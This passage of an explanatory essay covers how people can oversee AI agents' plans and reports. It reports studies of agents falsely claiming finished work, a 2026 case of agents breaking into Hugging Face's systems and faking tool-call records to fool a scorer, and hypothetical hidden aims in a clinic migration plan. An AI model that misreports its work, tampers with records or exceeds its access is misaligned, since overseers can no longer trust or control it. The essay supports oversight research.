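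The test for reading a file was lenient. A file counted if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Another AI model then sorted the reports on those incomplete reviews. The table shows four of the 12 models and the total:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Stayed silent | Falsely claimed a complete review |
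|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it omits or denies the gap. By that measure, 59% to 96% of such reports were misleading, depending on the model. Grok-4.6's users would have learned about the gap in 24% of cases, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 5, although Grok would look much better than Claude if only false statements were counted.

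There were 366 complete reviews and 409 false claims that a review was complete. Even if every complete review came with such a claim, only 47% of the claims would be true. An admission that a review is incomplete is much more informative, because an agent has little to gain by falsely reporting a gap.

Agents that did not see every file missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted. Agents that saw every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed 77%, but their users knew to look further.

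In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to hand parts of the review to other agents improved coverage but didn't make the reports much more honest. Where gaps remained, 83% to 100% of each model's reports were still misleading.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only the final report may be rewarding agents for appearing to finish. OpenAI had earlier trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews, 94% were misleading. The earlier training evidently didn't solve the problem, though this result doesn't show that it failed.

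These percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. The study used only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports on ordinary work against the records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The reports came from the same public collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies aren't independent.

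Many of the faulty claims accompanied real work. In one session, an agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". It had run a health check, but on an older version, and the new one hadn't started yet. Yang and colleagues classified 339 faulty claims and found that 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. They found these claims through cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded, so the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

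They also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to compare each claim in a report with the full record of the session. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of FaithDetector's improvement may come from making the model examine every claim, regardless of the categories of error it looks for.

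The output of automatic checkers still needs to be verified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model to judge whether the log supported each claim. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the overall rate of unsupported claims that the model reported.

### Before and after the work

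These studies concern reports that agents write after the work, which can misstate what happened. The clinic manager instead approves a summary beforehand. That summary may misdescribe the plan, which checking it against the 400 steps would catch. It may also describe the plan correctly but turn out wrong because the agent later departs from the plan, and catching that requires a log of what the agent does over the weekend.

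Neither comparison catches the omission in the clinic's summary if it only checks for false statements. "Clean up the old system and switch it off" accurately describes the steps that delete the logs. A detector like FaithDetector could pass all eight lines because it starts from the claims in the text. To find omissions, it would have to start from the steps and identify those the manager would want to know about.

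This direction is probably easier to automate before the work than after it, because the whole plan already exists, nothing irreversible has happened, and a second AI can read every step in moments. None of these studies measured how well summaries written for approval cover the plans they describe. The one-in-eleven figure is a poor guide, because someone who writes a summary to get a decision may choose to mention different things than someone reporting on finished work.

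### What a biased summarizer can credibly say

A proposer that summarizes its own plan may also be aiming for a particular decision. Two classic results in economics reach nearly opposite conclusions about what a reader can learn from a writer with a stake in the outcome.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied messages that take no effort to send and that the receiver cannot check. Imagine that only the AI knows how many days of access it will need for repairs after the move, and that the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The manager wants to grant exactly that many days, but the AI always wants half a day more. If she believed the exact figures it reported, the AI would add half a day to each one. Once she learned to subtract the half day, the AI would add more.

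Only vaguer messages are stable, and here there can be at most three:

| Days the repairs need | Message | Days she grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.3 | Short | 0.7 |
| 1.3 to 4.7 | Medium | 3.0 |
| 4.7 to 10 | Long | 7.3 |

The AI now has no reason to lie. When the repairs need 1.3 days, it would like about 1.8, which is halfway between 0.7 and 3.0. It prefers "short" when the repairs need less than 1.3 days and "medium" when they need more.

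In general, let the unknown quantity run from 0 to 1 and let *b* be the bias. In the example, half a day out of ten gives *b* = 0.05. Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one before it to keep the AI indifferent at the boundary. If the first of *N* ranges has length *L*, the lengths add up to

*N* · *L* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* must be greater than zero, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, 0.1 allows two and 0.25 allows only one. With a bias of 0.25, the AI always wants 2.5 days more than the manager does, and this fairly modest disagreement is enough that she learns nothing from its message and grants five days whatever it says.

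In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered claims that the reader can verify. The informed party may keep quiet, but a lie would be caught. Suppose a plan creates zero, one, two or three outside copies of the records, each number equally likely, and the AI wants the manager to think the number is low.

If the manager assumed that a silent AI had the average number of copies, 1.5, an AI with zero or one would do better by telling her. She would then assume that a silent AI had two or three, for an average of 2.5, so an AI with two would tell her as well. Only an AI with three would stay silent, and she could infer the number from its silence. A sceptical reader can learn every fact this way, even if the AI discloses only what helps it.

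Plan review meets some of the conditions for this happier result:

- *The reader can verify the claim.* This holds for claims about the steps, such as "no account stays open after Sunday". It doesn't hold for a claim about how long repairs will take, which is closer to Crawford and Sobel's case.
- *The reader assumes the worst about silence.* Reviewers seldom seem to do this, and participants in the study of travel and payment plans trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones. A manager who sees nothing about logs will probably assume that nothing happens to them.
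- *The reader knows that there is a question and that the AI has the answer.* The manager may never have thought about logs, and the AI may not have either.
- *Disclosure costs nothing.* Telling her about all 400 steps would use up the time that the summary was supposed to save.

The clinic would come closer to these conditions if each plan came with a short form about deletions, open accounts and outside companies, and the manager rejected any plan that left an answer blank. She would read a few answers instead of 400 steps, and she wouldn't have to interpret silence.

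She would still have to verify the answers. The agents in OverclaimBench knew they had to say what they had covered, and many gave a false answer. Lying is impossible in Grossman and Milgrom's sense only if something checks for it. For the clinic's form, a simple program could compare the list of open accounts with the steps that create and close accounts.

Both theories also assume that the informed party predicts how the reader will react and chooses its words accordingly. A language model may have learned to be more candid than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. It may also have learned to habitually report that a job is complete, without trying to influence any particular decision. The theories are most useful for showing which claims the manager shouldn't accept on trust, even from a proposer whose aims are close to hers.

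### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

Asking the right question doesn't guarantee an answer that reflects what the AI knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that predicts the consequences of actions very well, so the answer to a question is somewhere in its internal calculations. Its developers train a *reporter*, an extra part that uses those calculations to answer questions.

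They want a reporter that says what the model knows. Training might instead produce one that works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and says that. Suppose the manager asks whether the clinic's old logs still exist:

| Situation | Reporter that says what the model knows | Reporter that says what a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are in a readable archive | They exist | They exist |
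| The AI deleted them, and the folder is empty | They are gone | They are gone |
| The AI deleted them, but an archive file with the right name remains | They are gone | They exist |

If the developers train only on the first two kinds of case, both reporters get full marks. Adding the third kind makes things worse if the file fools the people who supply the answers, because training then rewards the second reporter.

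The developers could create such files themselves and supply the true answer. That would rule out a reporter that imitates a careless manager, but not one that imitates the developers, who know about the files they planted but don't know every other way evidence can mislead. More careful labeling reduces the number of cases where the two reporters differ, but it doesn't show which one the developers have.

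The problem is less severe for the clinic, because someone can open the archive file and check it. Eliciting latent knowledge would mostly save work there, since a trustworthy answer would replace many such checks.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tried a practical way of reading a model's internal state. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, on each of three small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters). Each probe estimated the risk that an agent's final report would claim success on a task that the agent hadn't completed as required.

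When a faithful run was paired with an unfaithful one, the probe gave the unfaithful run the higher risk score in 91% to 93% of pairs. Other language models that judged the runs from the outside reached 83% to 84% at best. On average, unfaithful runs already had higher risk scores before the agent wrote its report.

When the score passed a threshold, the system told the agent to check its record and correct itself. In tests on two of the models with three prompts, this lowered the share of unfaithful reports from 57% to 16% on average. A plain request for honesty also helped a good deal. For Qwen3-8B, replacing a prompt that pressed it to finish with one that asked for honesty reduced the share from 81% to 33%, and adding the probe reduced it to 10%.

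The probe may partly detect trouble with the task rather than an intention to hide that trouble. Xu and colleagues created the failures by restricting tools or making files unavailable, so all the unfaithful runs came from tasks that had gone wrong, while many of the faithful ones came from tasks that had gone well. This isn't a serious fault in a warning system, since trouble with a task is a good reason to check the report.

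It matters more for eliciting latent knowledge. People had labeled every run, so the experiment couldn't test the probe on runs that would have fooled people. The method also needs access to a model's internals. A company that sells AI systems has this access to its own models, but the clinic probably doesn't.

### Effects the proposer never considers

Even a perfect reporter can't reveal what the model hasn't worked out. John Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) applies this to the search for harmful thoughts. An AI might do great damage as a side effect of other work, without thinking about harming or deceiving people. An overseer who looks for such thoughts would find none.

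In the discussion below the post, Wentworth compares this to a political dispute. He would find out which one or two officials make the decision and go to them. He wouldn't need to deceive opponents who protested in the wrong place. He could ignore them, because their protest wouldn't affect his plan.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI is much less likely to seize a great deal of power without thinking about deception. People will try to notice such an attempt, so if they miss it, the most obvious explanation is that the AI worked to keep them from noticing. He suggested that people could also ask the AI questions, every five minutes if necessary, such as whether people will be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed. In most cases, he thought, a misaligned AI could answer correctly well before it became powerful enough to be dangerous, so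 a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

Wentworth saw three ways for this to fail. People may not ask. The AI may give a plausible answer without using the information it has, since nobody knows how to train it to use that information when it answers. And people may not know which questions to ask. Asking whether they will be happy, for example, misses effects that they would never notice but would dislike if they did.

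Shlegeris maintained that a model can't be both dangerous and good at its training tasks without thinking about deception. Rohin Shah, also in the discussion, supported this by arguing that an AI that people can still switch off has to avoid many easy plans, such as asking for more resources, because they would reveal its aims. Something must have steered it away from those plans. If the AI didn't avoid them by thinking about what people would notice, its training may have steered it away earlier, and overseers might have seen that happen during training.

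Training on approval could steer a proposer in this way, for instance if reviewers kept rejecting plans that openly asked for permanent access.

Another commenter, leogao, divided harmful effects by what the AI knows about them, and the division fits the clinic well:

| Effect | Example at the clinic | Would an honest reporter reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI intends it | The account stays open to help win a maintenance contract | Yes |
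| The AI knows about it but doesn't care | Without the logs, the clinic can't investigate a privacy breach | Yes |
| The AI doesn't know about it | A nurse's weekly vaccine list depends on the old system | No |

The third group includes some effects that the AI could have discovered with more care and some that nobody could have foreseen. The AI could probably have discovered the nurse's list, since the old system would show that someone exports the same data every Monday.

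A question can also change what the AI considers. Donald Hobson, another commenter, argued that a very capable AI would keep track of all the consequences that might matter. Wentworth replied, "Lazy data structures", which compute a value only when something needs it. If so, an AI may be able to work out what happens without the logs but never do so until someone asks.

Shlegeris's proposal therefore looks rather good for plans like the clinic's, provided the questions are specific. Asking "In the past year, who has used each thing that this plan deletes?" makes the AI look for the nurse's list, whereas asking "Will we be happy?" leaves the AI to decide what to look for. Wentworth's third objection still applies to effects that none of the questions cover, and it gets stronger the less the plan resembles anything people have done before.

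### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer or an automatic monitor can read it. The reasoning might show an aim that the summary leaves out, or an effect that the AI considered and dismissed.

Outsiders often see very little of a model's reasoning. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied (11.5%) contained any separate record of it. The median entry was 40 characters long, about the length of "Let me check the configuration file now." The researchers think this is consistent with summarized reasoning rather than the original text. Anyone reading such a summary is again relying on a summarizer. Developers can keep the full text of their own models' reasoning, so they can monitor it much better than a clinic can.

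Even the full text can leave out why a model made a choice. Smyth and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models' written explanations omitted what had driven their answers. A preference for one storage provider could be especially hard to find in a model's reasoning, because choosing among four good options takes little thought. The reasoning may contain only a sensible remark about the provider's reliability. If developers penalize a model for writing down bad aims, it may also learn to stop writing them down.

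The record of an agent's actions is usually better evidence than its reasoning, but the agent may be able to tamper with that record too. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that record what an agent did. The clinic should keep its log of the weekend's work somewhere the AI can't write to.

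Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile when it is available, because a remark that reveals an unapproved aim can be strong evidence even though the absence of one is weak evidence. Suppose a proposer that aims to get the maintenance contract mentions this in its reasoning half the time, and one without this aim does so once in 1,000 plans. Finding such a remark multiplies the odds that the proposer has the aim by 500, while finding none only cuts them by about half.
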